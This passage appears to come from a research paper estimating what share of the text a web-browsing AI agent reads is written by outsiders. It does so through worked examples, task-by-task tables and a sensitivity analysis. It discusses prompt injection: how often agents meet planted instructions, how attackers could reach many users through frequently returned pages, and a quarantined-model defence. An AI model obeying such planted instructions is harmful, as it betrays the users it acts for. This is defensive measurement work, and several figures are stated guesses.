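Here *n_k* is the number of pages of kind *k* that the agent opens, *L_k* is the average number of words it receives from each one, and *s_k* is the outsiders' share of those words. The weight *w_k* is the fraction of all the words the agent receives that come from pages of kind *k*. The sum in the denominator runs over all kinds, so the weights add up to 1.

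As before, sellers, advertisers and embedded services count as outsiders, and the owners of listed sites count only on the search results page.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill on the supplier's website, and it opens five pages. The login, account and bill pages contain 1,400 words, and other companies wrote 3% of them, in a cookie dialog and a chat box. The payment page contains 600 words, and a payment company wrote 15% of them. These word counts and shares are invented. The outsiders' share is

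*S* = 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 15% = 6.6%

The public cannot write on any of these pages. But suppose the agent first looks in the user's inbox for the account number and reads 1,000 words there, 95% of them written by other people. The inbox then makes up a third of what the agent reads, and the share that outsiders can write rises to 36%.

The other task is choosing headphones for someone who wears glasses. The agent reads a page of search results, two magazine reviews, three product pages like the invented one described at the start, and a forum thread.

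| Kind of page | Pages | Words | Weight | Outsiders' share | Contribution to *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 1 | 800 | 3.5% | 90% | 3.2 points |
| Magazine reviews | 2 | 4,000 | 17.5% | 20% | 3.5 points |
| Product pages | 3 | 15,000 | 65.8% | 66% | 43.4 points |
| Forum thread | 1 | 3,000 | 13.2% | 90% | 11.8 points |
| All | 7 | 22,800 | 100% | 62% | 61.9 points |

Some evidence supports the forum figure: readers wrote about 91% of the words in a typical Spiegel Online article and its comments combined. The 20% for magazines is a guess. In this task, outsiders wrote 14,120 words, about a hundred times the 132 they wrote in the bill task without the inbox.

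The formula counts each word once, although text from a page the agent opened early, such as the inbox, can stay in the model's input for many steps.

### The chance of meeting one bad page

An attacker may need only one page. If a fraction *p* of pages are of some particular sort, the chance that *n* pages include at least one of them is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This assumes that the pages are independent, as if the agent had drawn each one at random.

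For example, on 27.6% of the landing pages that Iqbal crawled, at least one element that could submit a form came from a third party, but the browser attributed it to the site. For the electricity supplier's five pages, the formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.724⁵, or 80%, that at least one has such an element. But all five belong to one site and probably load many of the same scripts. If they all had the same third-party elements, the chance would be 27.6%, and the true figure is probably closer to that than to 80%.

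The seven pages of the headphones task come from five sites: the search engine, the two magazines, the marketplace and the forum. If pages on the same site are alike and the sites are independent, the chance is 80%. So the formula gives a reasonable answer when *n* counts sites, but can be badly wrong when *n* counts pages of one site.

The result is very different for hostile text. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions planted by outsiders on about two in a million crawled pages, which is a minimum. At that rate, an agent that reads seven pages per task would encounter such instructions about once in roughly 70,000 tasks. An agent-maker whose users ran ten million such tasks a month would have about 140 encounters. The pages aren't independent here either, because Zhang and colleagues found that some are returned however a question is worded. An attacker who can write on one of those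 pages would reach many users who ask about that subject, which the web-wide average would hide.

For an ordinary agent, which may follow a single planted instruction, this chance matters more than the share. The share matters more in a design described by Nikolić and colleagues, where a quarantined model looks at each hidden element in a separate call with a fresh context. A review containing an order to report every review as positive can then corrupt only the answer about itself. On the headphones page, that would change one of 45 answers. To change the overall verdict, an attacker would have to write a substantial fraction of the reviews.

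### Estimates for seven kinds of task

The table applies the weighted share to seven kinds of task. The second column gives each kind's approximate share of Comet's requests. Shopping requests that involved analysing product information count as comparing products, and the other shopping requests count as buying a named item, although some of those were only searches.

| Kind of task | Share of Comet requests | Low | High | Basis |
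|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing accounts and filling in forms | 7.4% | 1% | 15% | Low is a guess for a site without adverts. High follows from Iqbal's element count if third parties' elements have half as many words as the site's |
| Buying a named item | 4.4% | 10% | 60% | Low is a guess for a shop that sells its own goods and has no reviews. High comes from the invented marketplace page |
| Comparing products | 5.6% | 30% | 70% | Variations on the headphones task |
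| Booking travel | 6.7% | 15% | 70% | Guesses, for an airline's own site and for a hotel platform |
| Answering a question by search | 7.9% | 15% | 40% | Measured shares of links to user platforms, with guesses for the other pages |
| Reading forums, social media or email | 16.0% | 60% | 95% | Low is a guess for a short thread. High is a little above the Spiegel Online figure |
| Handling issues in a code repository | 1.1% | 20% | 85% | Guesses, for a project the user mostly wrote and for a busy public discussion |

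No row rests on a direct measurement of the words agents receive. The search row comes closest. Suppose the agent reads a results page of 500 words, 90% of them by listed sites, and then opens five pages of 1,500 words. Outsiders write 90% of the words on the large user platforms and a smaller share elsewhere. Three measured shares of links to user platforms then give three results:

| Links to user platforms | Where the figure comes from | Outsiders' share on other pages (guess) | Outsiders' share of the task |
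|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Citations on politics, health and the environment | 5% | 15% |
| 15% | Sources in Google's AI summaries | 10% | 26% |
| 23% | Pages retrieved for topics with many users' posts | 20% | 39% |

The high figure for buying a named item is 57%. It assumes the agent reads 2,000 words of the marketplace's own search results, 60% of them written by sellers, then one product page, then 1,000 words of basket and checkout pages, 5% of them written by outsiders. If the user names a manufacturer's own shop, the agent may read little outsider-written text besides a cookie dialog and a payment form.

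Travel has a wide range because the requests vary so much. Booking.com, where outsiders write the hotel listings, received 55% of Comet's lodging requests. A flight search on Skyscanner, the leading site for flights, returns mostly times and prices. These come from airlines and travel agents, so they count as outsiders' text, but they leave little room for an instruction.

In a code repository, the outsiders' share depends on whose project it is. GitHub owns the site, so everyone who writes there except the user counts as an outsider, including the user's colleagues. An agent that tidies the settings of someone's private project reads mostly GitHub's menus and the user's own files, while an agent that sorts bug reports on a popular public project reads strangers' prose. These are shares of the text an agent reads, but few of the GitLab tasks that Piet and colleagues classified would need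 a model to read any of it.

Weighted by their shares of Comet's requests, the rows average 29% at the low end and 64% at the high end. But the seven kinds of task cover only about half of the requests. The other half includes coursework, documents and spreadsheets, games, music and video. If outsiders had written none of the text in that half, the average over all requests would be 14% to 32%. The true average must be higher, because the missing half includes many of the visits to YouTube, where other people write the titles, descriptions and comments.

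### Which input moves the answer most

Changing one input at a time in the headphones task shows how much each of them matters.

| Change | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| The agent reads only the search results and the magazine reviews | 32% |
| It reads three forum threads instead of one | 68% |
| Each product page displays eight reviews instead of 45 | 53% |
| A data feed replaces the product pages | 64% |
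| The magazine pages contain 2.6 times as much outsider text | 68% |
| Sellers don't count as outsiders | 51% |
| The magazines' owners count as outsiders | 76% |

The choice of pages affects the result more than any other input, moving it 36 points, from 32% to 68%. The factor of 2.6 in the table is the ratio between browsing pages and crawled pages in Villa and Tan's counts, and applying it to the magazines changes the result by only six points. For a shopping agent, a record of which pages it opens and how much it reads there would therefore improve the estimate more than better counts of outsiders' text on ordinary articles.

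The feed barely changes the outsiders' share of the text, but it cuts their words from 14,120 to 6,620, so the word count is a better guide than the share to how much text a defence has to check.

When an agent answers a question by searching, the share depends even more on who counts as an outsider than on which pages it opens. In the middle case above, outsiders wrote 26% of what the agent read. If the owners of the five sites it opened also counted as outsiders, the share would be over 99%, because only the search engine's own few words would be excluded.

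There is a good case for counting site owners as outsiders when the user hasn't chosen the site. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill on the electricity supplier's site has chosen whom to trust, but someone who asks which dishwasher is quietest hasn't chosen any of the sites the agent opens. Nikolić and colleagues assume that owners are honest, but they suggest applying their defence to a list of trusted domains that the browser or the user maintains, with weaker defences for unknown pages. Under a rule like that, the 15% to 40% in the table would apply only to searches that stay on listed sites.

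For an agent that does many kinds of work, the average share depends most on the mix of tasks. Forums, social media and email make up about a third of the requests that the seven rows cover, and without them the average would fall from 29–64% to 14–50%. The mix varies a lot between users. Shopping was 25% of requests from people in advanced manufacturing and 5% of those from students, while travel was 35% of requests from people in hospitality.

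Lazer and colleagues found that Americans browsing for themselves spend about half of their desktop time on social media and email. If these also made up about half of agents' requests, and the other six kinds of task kept their relative sizes, the average would rise to between 37% and 72%.
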